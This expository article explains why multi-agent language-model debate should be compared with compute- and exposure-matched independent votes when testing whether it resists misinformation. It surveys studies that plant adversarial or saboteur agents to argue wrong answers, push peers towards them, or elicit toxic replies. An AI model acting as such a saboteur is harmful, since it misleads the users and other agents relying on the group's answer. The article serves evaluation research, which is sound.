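# Compute-matched single-model baselines for judging whether groups of language models resist errors

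## What does it mean to say that a group of language models resists errors?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Several instances of such a model can work on one question together. Each instance, called an *agent*, has its own prompt and its own turn to answer. In the best-known arrangement, *multi-agent debate*, the agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Developers hope this improves reasoning, and some also expect it to protect against false information, because if one agent picks up a false claim from a web page, the others should notice. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) list robustness against misinformation among the benefits that earlier researchers had proposed for such groups, and then test it.

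The claim that a group of language models resists errors is hard to pin down because a debating group differs from a single model in two ways. Its members exchange messages, and it produces several answers instead of one. The extra answers matter even without this exchange, because a language model can easily answer the same question in different ways.

### Why a model does not always repeat itself

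A language model works in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a score $z_i$, which depends on all the text so far. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. A second program, the decoder, then picks a token. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

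*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

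At temperature 1, a sampling decoder picks a token other than the most likely one in more than a third of runs. Every later token depends on that choice, so one early difference can lead to a different solution and a different final answer. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so someone who fixes its seed and every other condition of the run can reproduce the output, though there are many conditions to fix. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a separate source of variation in which small numerical fluctuations in the computation can reorder tokens of mid-range probability.

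A model can give different final answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question of a multiple-choice knowledge test ten times, and counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option at least nine times. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model from Meta, answered 79% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 62% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0. Its average accuracy hardly changed (64.5%, 63.4% and 61.6%), so a model's benchmark score can stay nearly the same even when its answers to individual questions vary considerably. The larger Llama-3.3-70B answered 98%, 96% and 94% of the questions consistently at the same temperatures.

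A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong option at least nine times in ten on 18% of the questions, and asking it again would hardly help on those.

### Self-consistency: sample, then count

*Self-consistency* uses the variation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a replacement for greedy decoding. It has three steps.

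1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer (this is chain-of-thought prompting).
2. Sample many complete responses to that same prompt.
3. Discard the reasoning, keep the final answers, and return the most frequent one.

Given answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, self-consistency returns the most common one, which is the $a$ that maximises $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$. This is an *independent vote*, a vote over answers that were each generated without access to the others.

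Self-consistency is based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to lead to the same final answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding produced 60 − 20 = 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. Two sampled responses did the arithmetic in different ways and both reached the correct answer, 25.

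On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples instead of using greedy decoding raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The code-davinci-002 version of GPT-3 also gained 17.9 percentage points, going from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models are old now, but researchers still use the method for comparison, and Becker and colleagues build their own baseline on it.

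The 17.9-point difference is between forty responses and one, and the agents in the experiment did not talk to each other. Debate can be credited only with what it adds beyond this difference.

The gain isn't automatic either. By a rough calculation from Pinhanez and colleagues' figures, the most frequent of ten answers from Llama-3-8B-instruct at temperature 1.0 was right on about 64% of questions, even with ties counted in the model's favour, compared with 61.6% for an average single answer. Their prompt asked for the letter before the explanation, and most runs stopped after three tokens. The model therefore didn't reason before answering, so sampling couldn't produce different lines of reasoning, which probably explains much of why the gain was so small. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or option letters.

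### Debate: let the answers meet

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) also start with several independent answers from copies of one model, but then let the copies communicate.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The program pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
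3. This exchange repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The group returns a final answer. Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always converged on one. Later implementations often take a majority vote over the last round, and the "consensus" rule that Becker and colleagues test takes the answer of whoever speaks last.

An example from Du and colleagues shows how reading a peer's work can help. Two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reached 225 by trial and error. The other computed 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the correct total, 595. A vote over these first answers would have been a tie. After reading the other agent's work, the first agent corrected its ruby count but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It adopted 595 a round later.

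In the main experiment, three agents using a ChatGPT model debated for two rounds. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single agent scored 77%, a majority vote without discussion 81%, and debate 85%. The margins of error on these figures range from 3.5 to 4.2 points, so the four-point gap between voting and debate is too small to be reliable, and the vote also used fewer responses. The 100 problems are also a small part of the benchmark's full test set, which has 1,319 problems according to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On a separate test of plain arithmetic, the gap was wider, with 69.0% for the vote and 81.8% for debate.

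Du and colleagues report that in some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which no vote over the opening answers could have achieved. But they also describe the agents as "agreeable", and some debates settled on a wrong answer that the agents confidently affirmed. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

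Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the two procedures in a notation that makes their kinship plain. Let $y_{i,0}$ be agent $i$'s opening answer, $y_{i,t}$ its answer after $t$ rounds of reading and revising, and $\mathcal{V}$ the rule that returns the most frequent answer. With $N$ agents, voting returns

$$y_0 = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0})$$

and a debate of $T$ rounds returns

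$$y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}).$$

When $T = 0$, the debate is the same as the vote. Both start with the same independent answers and count answers the same way at the end, so only the rounds of discussion can make their results differ.

### Three ways for an error to enter

The mistakes discussed so far are ones that models make without being misled. Misleading input can also cause mistakes, and what a group can do about it depends on how the input arrives.

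Every agent in a group may have the same false passage in its prompt, as it would if all of them read the same bad search result. Becker and colleagues measured how such a passage affects a single model by appending it to the question as extra information, with no warning that it might be false. Across three models and three tasks, a false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, while irrelevant or empty text typically lowered it by at most 6, so the harm comes mostly from what the passage says rather than from the added text. When every agent has read the passage, they all start with this handicap, and the group has no member that has seen the question without it.

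A false passage may also appear in only some of the agents' prompts. An agent whose prompt contains it is *exposed*, and the others are *unexposed*. Becker and colleagues gave the passage to none, one, two or all of three agents. The exposed agents were not told to deceive anyone. They followed the same protocol as the rest and were free to drop the claim. A group with one exposed member may answer correctly simply because the other two outvote it, which they can do without any conversation.

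Finally, somebody may plant an agent told to argue for a wrong answer. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates among three agents, one of which was an adversary of this kind. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, though GPT-4o held up best. Over the rounds, the other agents' agreement with the adversary moved in the opposite direction to accuracy.

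Results for an adversary, whose task is to defend the wrong answer, don't apply to an agent that has merely read something false and may never give that answer. In Becker and colleagues' debates with one exposed agent, that agent stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn only 30 to 64% of the time, even though the debates used passages that two other language models had checked for their ability to mislead. A group that resists errors when one agent is exposed may also not resist them when all are, because it no longer has an unexposed majority.

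### Robustness, and why it differs from accuracy

*Robustness* concerns what a system loses. Take its accuracy on a set of questions, add the misleading input, and subtract the new accuracy from the old:

$$\text{loss} = \text{accuracy without the misleading input} - \text{accuracy with it}$$

A system is more robust if it loses less accuracy when given misleading input. Its accuracy under misleading input is a different quantity, and the two can rank systems in opposite orders. A program that answers a two-option test by flipping a coin is useless but perfectly robust, because it scores about 50% whatever its prompt contains. Similarly, UL2-20B with greedy decoding scores 4.1% on GSM8K, so it could never lose more than 4.1 points.

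A less artificial case sits in the data of Wang and colleagues. They corrupted the worked examples in the prompt of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, by replacing the numbers in the reasoning with random ones, and tested it on GSM8K with and without self-consistency. (The last column is a subtraction from their figures.)

| LaMDA-137B on GSM8K | Correct examples | Corrupted examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
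| One greedy answer | 17.1% | 14.9% | 2.2 points |
| Vote over 40 samples | 27.7% | 23.4% | 4.3 points |

Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement in robustness, which is true in the sense that the vote with a corrupted prompt beats the single answer with a correct one. But the corrupted prompt lowered the vote's score by nearly twice as many points as the single answer's, and by a somewhat larger share of the original score (about 16% against 13%). Someone choosing a system to deploy would still want the vote, but its advantage comes from a higher starting score, and these results don't show that voting protects a model from bad input.

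Debates can have the opposite problem of starting from a lower score. On Complex Web Questions, a test that requires several facts per answer, Becker and colleagues found that the debate's instructions alone reduced the accuracy of a single Llama-3.3 agent from 64% to 53%, without any false passages. A debate that starts 11 points lower has less accuracy to lose and might seem robust for that reason, so a loss is hard to interpret without the starting score.

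### Talking, or only counting?

If a debating group loses less accuracy than a single model when given a false passage, the agents may have caught the error by reading each other's reasoning. Or the group may have done better only because it had several answers to count, in which case the same number of agents would have done as well without communicating.

Researchers have already questioned whether discussion explains the gains from debate on ordinary tasks, where the input isn't misleading. Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that debate is better understood as a way of reaching consistency across several responses than as critique. On their account, it differs from self-consistency mainly in that the models settle the vote themselves instead of leaving it to a tally. Choi and colleagues likewise ask whether the gains come from communication or from aggregating several outputs. The question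 matters more when the input is misleading, because people who rely on a group to filter out bad information are usually relying on the discussion to do the filtering. Comparing the group with one misled model can't show whether the discussion protects the group or only having several answers does, because the single model has neither.

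## Why is one misled model the wrong yardstick for a group?

A group has two advantages over one misled model before its members exchange any messages. It draws more samples, and a smaller share of them has the misleading text in context.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question picks the right option with probability 0.8 if its prompt is clean and 0.2 if its prompt contains a false passage. Suppose also that these probabilities are the same for every question and that the samples are independent, which real samples often aren't. One model shown the false passage then scores 0.20.

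If we take three samples and put the passage in only one of the three prompts, the majority vote is right with probability 0.704. The majority is right if both unexposed samples are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It is also right if only one of them is right and the exposed sample is right too, which adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.064. The same method gives the other cases.

| Illustration | Accuracy | Loss from the clean case |
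|---|---|---|
| One sample, unexposed | 0.800 | |
| One sample, exposed | 0.200 | 60.0 points |
| Vote of three, none exposed | 0.896 | |
| Vote of three, one exposed | 0.704 | 19.2 points |
| Vote of three, two exposed | 0.296 | 60.0 points |
| Vote of three, all exposed | 0.104 | 79.2 points |

The group with one exposed member scores 50 points higher than the single exposed model because the two unexposed members outvote the exposed one. This protection is called *dilution*. Someone comparing only those two scores might well call the gap robustness, but each sample in this example is generated without access to the others' answers, and dilution works even if the exposed member never detects a problem. If the passage misled that member every time, the vote would still score 0.64.

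### More samples or fewer misled ones?

Drawing one of the three samples at random instead of counting votes separates the two advantages. The drawn sample is the exposed one a third of the time, so it is right with probability (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.60. Exposing one sample in three instead of all of them therefore adds 40 percentage points to the misled model's 0.20, and voting adds another 10.4.

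That split depends on the order of the steps. If the misled model first gets three samples, all still exposed to the passage, its accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.104, because a majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely, and an exposed sample is more likely to be wrong than right. Removing the passage from two of the prompts then adds 60 points. Accuracy reaches 0.704 in either order, without any discussion.

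Giving the misled model as many samples as the group is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair. In this example it would make the group look even better, because a vote among three exposed samples is less accurate than a single exposed answer. The useful reference is an *exposure-matched vote*, an independent vote in which the same share of samples is exposed as in the group. That vote scores 0.704 here. A debating group that scored 0.65 would be 45 points ahead of the misled model but 5 points behind the vote, so its discussion would have done net harm. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on real models and attribute debate's apparent robustness with one exposed agent in three to dilution.

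### Group size and exposed share

Dilution also complicates claims that larger groups are safer, because adding clean agents to a group with one exposed member lowers the share of members that are exposed.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied attackers who know only one agent in a group and try to push the whole group towards a wrong answer. In groups of more than two, they counted an attack as successful if most agents ended up with the attacker's answer. Their largest group had 101 agents, made up of one target and 100 copies of another model. Attacks succeeded less often as the group grew, and Liu and colleagues attributed this to stronger majority voting and there being only one manipulated agent. But when they kept the proportion of targeted agents constant, the success rate could increase with group size.

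Independent votes can produce both patterns. The illustrative table below compares the earlier example (0.8 and 0.2) with a harsher case, in which unexposed samples are right 70% of the time and exposed samples are never right.

| Chance of being right (unexposed / exposed) | 3 voters, 1 exposed | 9 voters, 1 exposed | 9 voters, 3 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.704 | 0.953 | 0.784 |
| 0.7 / 0 | 0.490 | 0.806 | 0.420 |

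With one exposed voter, tripling the group helps a lot in both rows. With a third of the voters exposed, it helps a little in the first row, where the average voter is right 60% of the time, and hurts in the second, where the average voter is right just under 47% of the time. This is because a larger vote more reliably follows the average voter, whether that voter tends to be right or wrong. Liu and colleagues' agents did talk before the count, so conversation may have contributed to the observed rise, but a rise alone doesn't show that errors spread from agent to agent.

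### What have published studies compared?

A claim that a group is robust can be true without a compute-matched baseline, but the cause of the robustness remains unclear. Four papers on the subject leave it unclear in different ways.

In the oldest of these studies, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) gave models from the Llama-2 and GPT-3 families prompts written to draw out harmful replies, then scored the toxicity of the replies. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (also known as *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness*), Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a false programming fact in one of three agents that wrote code together. In *EH-Benchmark*, Pan, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents for eye medicine and tested it on altered multiple-choice questions. In *Agent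 Q-Mix*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to decide which agents should message each other, then replaced one of three agents with a saboteur.

| Study | What went wrong | What the group was up against | Equally sampled vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues | Hostile prompts, with one or both of two agents set up to be harmful | One agent answering once, or revising its own answer | No |
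| Pan and colleagues | Shuffled options and reworded wrong options | One model of the same size, and one larger | No |
| Ju and colleagues | A false fact in one coder of three | The same group without the false fact | Not in the main experiments |
| Jiang and colleagues | One agent in three answering wrongly on purpose | Other kinds of groups with the same sabotage | No |

Chern and colleagues varied the debate partner, so their results partly test for dilution. Their own toxicity classifier scores each reply from 0 to 1. A Llama-2 agent set up to be harmful started at 0.62. Its score fell to 0.53 after it revised its own answer twice, and to 0.43 after two rounds of debate with a harmless agent. When both agents were harmful, they ended at 0.52 and 0.53, about the same as revising alone. Debate's advantage over self-revision therefore seems to have depended on having a harmless partner.

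The harmless agent also got worse in the mixed debate, going from 0.28 to 0.36. Free-text replies can't be put to a majority vote, but averaging the two agents' scores gives a rough equivalent. The mixed pair averaged 0.39 after the debate, while a harmful agent revising alone (0.53) and a harmless one answering once (0.27) would average 0.40 without exchanging any messages. Debate looks better when scored by Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer, with 0.09 for the mixed pair against 0.11 for the two agents kept apart. But Chern and colleagues found Perspective API much less accurate than their own classifier on labelled messages, so these results give only some weak evidence that the discussion itself helps.

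Dilution can't explain Pan and colleagues' result, since every part of their system worked from the same altered question. They shuffled the answer options in 1,250 questions and replaced words in the wrong options with synonyms, then awarded points according to how close each chosen answer was to the right one. On the altered questions, Qwen2.5-32B alone scored 2,465 points and the group built around it scored 4,154. But besides extra samples, the group could search medical websites, which sometimes supplied the answer outright, and call programs trained to find lesions and other features in eye images. A vote among several copies of Qwen2.5-32B would be a useful baseline, but a single agent with the same search and image tools would be a more important one.

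Pan and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a separate test on unaltered questions, adding the parts of the system one at a time. On questions about treatment decisions, the version with search, tools and an agent to choose among them reached an F1 score of 0.844 (a measure that balances missed answers against false alarms). Adding an agent that checks the results and sends faulty work back raised the score to 0.919. Feedback between agents may well have helped, but the checking agent also triggers extra attempts, which could account for part of the gain.

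A more basic problem with Ju and colleagues' study is that the false information may not have been very harmful. Their coders worked with a project manager and a program that ran the code. The researchers might teach one coder, for example, that Python removes duplicates from a list with `distinct()`, when the correct function is `set()`. They planted such false claims in three ways, two that altered the model's parameters and one that used the prompt. They then measured how well the finished programs passed their tests.

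| Model used by the group | Success without the false fact | Success with it, across the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5% | 71.0 to 71.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 28.9 to 31.2% |
| InternLM 7B | 5.0% | 3.5 to 5.4% |

Ju and colleagues describe this stability as a capacity for self-repair. To show that the group repaired anything, they would need to know how much the same false fact harms a single coder's work, but their main experiments don't include a coder working alone. There is reason to think the harm would be small, since a programmer can usually work around one misremembered function. By their count, between 62% and 78% of the groups' programs didn't use the relevant knowledge even before the tampering. That share generally rose by a few points afterwards, which is some evidence of adaptation, but most of the programs didn't need to adapt. The InternLM group had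 almost no successes to begin with, so its success rate could hardly fall.

Ju and colleagues also tried larger groups of LLaMA coders, with the false fact still in only one of them. Scores rose with the false fact, from 28.6% to 31.5% in groups of four and from 21.3% to 26.3% in groups of five. These results therefore don't show dilution protecting the group, which would appear as a loss that shrinks as clean coders join. Ju and colleagues suggest that a false fact can act as a hint that a problem needs a particular method. That would fit these figures, but it isn't a case of a group resisting an error.

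Jiang and colleagues gave every group the same saboteur, which avoided the mismatch of comparing a group with a single misled model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, their system's score fell from 92.86% to 90.00%. A standard debate lost 8.57 points, and two other multi-agent systems lost 10.00 points each. The test had only 70 questions, so the losses were two, six and seven questions, and the gap of four or five questions between their system and the others is at most suggestive.

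Some evidence suggests that Agent Q-Mix did more than dilute the saboteur's influence. Jiang and colleagues found that the trained network had cut many of the saboteur's outgoing links, while the other two agents communicated more. A vote has no such mechanism, but it does limit a saboteur to one ballot in three. Agent Q-Mix also had a fourth agent, which the researchers did not sabotage, that read the three agents' answers and wrote the group's final answer. Their only non-group baseline was a single direct answer without sabotage, which scored 74.29%. Comparing Agent Q-Mix with three independent answers, one of them forced to be wrong, would show how many of the 70 questions the rerouting of messages saved. Those answers could be put to a vote or passed to the same final agent.

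### Isn't dilution a real benefit?

A developer could reasonably object that the cause makes no difference to users. If one agent in a three-agent system reads a false page and the system still answers correctly, users are better off than with a single model that read the same page. Where false pages reach agents separately, this is a good reason to use several samples instead of one.

The benefit is smaller than the 50 points of the opening example, however, because that figure assumes that the single model always reads the false page while only one agent in three does. In practice, the single model would sometimes not see the page either. Suppose that each prompt, in either system, independently has a one-in-three chance of containing the passage. The single model then scores 0.60 on average. The vote of three averages 0.648 over the cases in which zero, one, two or three agents are exposed,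 an advantage of about 5 points. If the three agents share one set of search results, so that all or none are exposed, the vote averages 0.632.

Diluting one misled model's answer among others doesn't justify the compute spent on discussion. A developer can get the same protection by having several copies of a model search separately and taking their most common answer. Debate adds further rounds of responses, and the extra compute is worthwhile only if debate outperforms this vote.

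Dilution also does not show that the agents can recognise false information, which matters when the share of exposed agents changes. In the example, exposing a second agent lowers the vote from 0.704 to 0.296. A developer who had tested the system with one exposed agent and concluded that it filters out misinformation would not expect this drop. Several agents are most likely to be exposed when many websites repeat a false claim, because agents that search separately will then each find it.

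## What has to be equal in a fair comparison?

Matching exposure removes only one of the differences between a debate and a vote. Debaters also read more text than voters, and researchers often give them different instructions, a different temperature or a different method of choosing an answer. Any of these differences can change the score even if the discussion has no effect.

Two systems cannot be matched on every resource at once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed method for such comparisons, lists six resources to record for both systems: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Researchers should declare which of these they are matching before they look at the results, because otherwise they can pick the one that makes their preferred system win.

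The resources compared don't always have to be exactly equal. If a vote does at least as well as a debate while using no more of the declared resource, there is no evidence that discussion helped. If the debate does better, the gain can be credited to discussion only if the vote used at least as much of that resource. A vote over the agents' opening answers always uses less, so the debate's extra responses might explain its better result. The same caution applies to Becker and colleagues' comparison of a three-sample vote with three agents talking for up to five turns.

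### Counting compute

The simplest unit to match is the generation, one complete response from a model. Three agents debating over three rounds produce nine generations, so the matching single-model vote uses nine samples. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran this comparison on 23 open-weight models and measured the compute each method used. The table gives the debate's compute divided by the vote's.

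| Task | Generated tokens | Total tokens | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.18 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.84 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| MMLU academic questions | 0.93 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| Commonsense questions | 1.10 | 3.80 | 1.82 |
| Short biographies | 1.26 | 4.09 | 1.95 |
| Mean | 1.06 | 3.42 | 1.61 |

The two sides wrote about the same amount, but the debaters' prompts had roughly ten times as many tokens because they included the other agents' earlier responses.

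Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts this reading into samples. Suppose the question takes $c$ tokens and every response takes $\ell$, so that one independent sample costs $c + \ell$. A debate with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds contains $KT$ responses. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest response of the $K-1$ others, which adds $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the same tokens would buy:

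$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

For three agents and three rounds, $k = 9 + 12r$. With a 100-token question and 300-token responses, $r$ is 0.75 and the debate uses as much compute as 18 samples. If each agent rereads everyone's responses from all earlier rounds, including its own, $k$ becomes $9 + 27r$, or about 29. Ferreira and colleagues' mean ratio of 3.42 corresponds to about 31 samples, which is consistent with agents keeping the whole transcript in their prompts.

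Matching the number of generations or generated tokens favours debate, because neither measure counts the tokens that models read. Matching total tokens favours the vote, because it counts a token that a model reads the same as one that it writes. Reading is usually faster, since a model can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to write its response one token at a time. In Ferreira and colleagues' runs, the debates used 3.4 times the tokens but took only 1.6 times as long.

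Elapsed time also tends to favour the vote, though by how much depends on the hardware. Independent samples can run in parallel, while a second round of debate cannot start until the first has finished. On Ferreira and colleagues' workstation, with two consumer graphics cards, the debate took about as long as 14 samples would, assuming time grows in proportion to the number of samples. A machine with spare capacity could draw many more in that time.

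So one nine-response debate may face a vote of 9, 14 or 31 samples, depending on the unit. The choice decides how much credit is left for discussion. If $v(k)$ is the accuracy of a $k$-sample vote, a three-agent debate's lead over a single answer splits into three parts:

$$p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{single}} = [v(3) - p_{\text{single}}] + [v(k) - v(3)] + [p_{\text{debate}} - v(k)]$$

Only $p_{\text{debate}} - v(k)$ can count as a gain from discussion. This difference shrinks as $k$ grows if larger votes are more accurate on the task.

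The size of the budget matters too, because a test at only one budget can show a large gap between methods or almost none. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) counts reading and reasoning against the same token budget. Under that rule, self-consistency matched or beat debate at 93% of 980 matched settings, and debate was significantly ahead at 0.5%. The gap was widest under small budgets, where reading other agents' answers left fewer tokens for reasoning, and it nearly disappeared under large ones.

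There is a case for matching the number of model calls instead of tokens. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) argue that token matching is hard to enforce and can mislead, because transcripts grow by varying amounts and models reason at different lengths. They therefore compared five rounds of debate between two GPT-4o agents with a vote over ten separate answers. The task was to infer unstated product features, such as shape, from a photograph and a title. They reported 87.91% for debate and 86.69% for the vote. They acknowledge that debate needs more context, and in their timings, adding one round of debate took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as answering once.

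Their result also shows why the number of rounds should be fixed in advance. The 87.91% figure is exactly the score obtained by picking the best number of rounds separately for each of the five product categories. In their breakdown by number of rounds, the five-round debate scores 86.83%, ahead of the vote by 0.14 points, or about two of the 1,610 products. (The category scores in that row average to 87.2%, so one of its figures is probably wrong.) The vote's score did not benefit from any similar selection. A two-round debate scored 87.42% with only four calls, so discussion may well have helped on this task, but a fair test would have to choose two rounds before seeing the scores.

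### Is a thinking budget a measure of thinking?

Many recent models reason at length before answering, and developers can often limit the length of that reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and five kinds of groups the same thinking budgets, from 100 to 10,000 tokens, on questions that require several linked facts. A single model could spend the whole budget in one call, while a group had to divide it among its members.

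Setting the same limit on thinking tokens did not make the single model and the debates use the same amount. With a limit of 10,000 on MuSiQue, one of the two tests, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working alone used 724 thinking tokens on average, while debates using the same model used 2,506. The single model was still more accurate, so the imbalance doesn't weaken that result. If the debates had been more accurate, their extra thinking would have been an obvious explanation.

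Tran and Kiela could not establish how much thinking Google's Gemini 2.5 models did. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. They recorded the number of thinking tokens the service reported, then made their own estimate by multiplying the number of words in the returned thinking text by 10/7. These are their averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue.

| Requested budget | Single model, reported | Single model, visible text | Debate, reported | Debate, visible text |
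|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 177 | 73 | 731 |
| 1,000 | 637 | 354 | 833 | 934 |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 | 4,390 | 1,686 |

When the requested thinking budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the service reported more than twice as many thinking tokens for the single model, but the amount of visible thinking hardly changed. At the highest budget, the reported count was 4.7 times the estimate from the visible text. At the lowest budget, the reported count was below the estimate.

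Tran and Kiela call the high counts inflated and suggest that the service may count reasoning it doesn't show. If so, the counts could be accurate and the visible text incomplete. We can't tell from the discrepancy alone which number is wrong. At the top budget, the debate still produced more thinking than the single model by either measure, 2.6 times as much by the reported count and 4.7 times as much by the visible text. Each call produces its own block of thinking, so equal requested budgets can favour a system that makes several calls.

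They still matched systems on the requested budget, the only quantity they could set. To offset the problem, they added a version of the single model prompted to identify ambiguities and weigh several interpretations before answering. At the top budget, visible thinking rose from 359 to 479 tokens and accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%. A group that had beaten only the ordinary single-model prompt might therefore have benefited from the single model leaving some of its thinking budget unused.

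### When one side runs out of room

A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the prompt and the response. An independent sample starts with little more than the question, but a debate transcript grows every round, and a model that writes tens of thousands of thinking tokens per turn can fill the window before the last round.

In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the transcript filled the context window for five of the 23 models, all long-form reasoners run with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong, making it look as though discussion had ruined their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-27B in groups of seven, 93 to 100% of final-round responses were empty on three tasks.

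Across 276 paired comparisons, debate originally trailed the vote by 1.84 percentage points. Excluding the comparisons in which a transcript had hit the context window limit reduced the gap to 0.30 points. When Ferreira and colleagues reran every affected case with a window of 131,000 tokens, debate trailed by 0.06 points, effectively a tie. The original window limit had therefore caused almost all of the deficit.

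Another fault in the same study biased the comparison in favour of debate. The study's software was meant to allow reasoning models up to 40,960 thinking tokens, but it identified those models by name and missed eight of them, which kept the default limit of 4,096. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, many of these models' independent samples ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. In the worst case, the software could extract an answer from only 60% of the responses used in the vote. Debate was less affected because agents in later rounds could use other agents' answers and finish sooner.

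Debate scored 3.2 points higher than voting with the fault in place, but the difference was not significant. It scored 0.6 points lower with the full thinking budget (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.2 to +1.0). The corrected debates contained only about 0.6 times as many tokens as the corrected votes, even though each side used nine generations. Prompts in the third round reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, which barely fit in even the larger window, so the software had to shorten the remaining responses.

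Researchers sometimes trim the messages agents exchange. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), each agent sees a clipped version of the other agents' responses. This shortens each agent's input, but it may remove the reasoning that the discussion is supposed to pass on.

### The same misleading text

When the test involves misinformation, debaters and voters should receive the same passages, because passages vary greatly in how strongly they mislead. On Becker and colleagues' two-option tasks, passages that two other models had checked for their ability to mislead lowered a single model's accuracy three to seven times as much as the rest did. A debate tested on mostly weak passages would look more robust than a vote tested on strong ones.

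The share exposed to the passage has to stay the same when the vote has more samples than the debate has agents. If one of three debaters reads the passage, a nine-sample vote needs three exposed samples. The size of the vote still affects the comparison. In the earlier illustration, a debate that scored 0.75 would beat the three-sample vote (0.704) but lose to the nine-sample vote (0.784), although both votes expose the same share as the debate.

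The position of the exposed agents also matters. In Becker and colleagues' debates, agents speak in a fixed order, and under the "consensus" rule the last speaker's answer becomes the group's. If the exposed agent always spoke last, the debate would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its share of misled members. Becker and colleagues therefore drew the exposed positions at random for each question and used the same draw for the vote, which falls back on its first sample when there is no majority. In one additional set of runs the exposed agent always spoke last, and they excluded those runs from the comparison with voting.

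### Prompts and temperature

Debate needs its own instructions, and these alone can lower accuracy. On Complex Web Questions, they lowered it by 11 points. Becker and colleagues used a different system prompt for voting, so part of any gap between debate and voting on this task could come from the wording of the prompts. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of discussion, they also ran single samples under the debate prompt and used those as the baseline without discussion.

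Personas cause a similar problem. When Ferreira and colleagues gave three agents nearly identical personas, accuracy on commonsense questions was 7.3 points lower than in an ordinary debate. Comparing a debate between agents with personas to a vote among copies without them would therefore measure the effect of the personas as well as the discussion.

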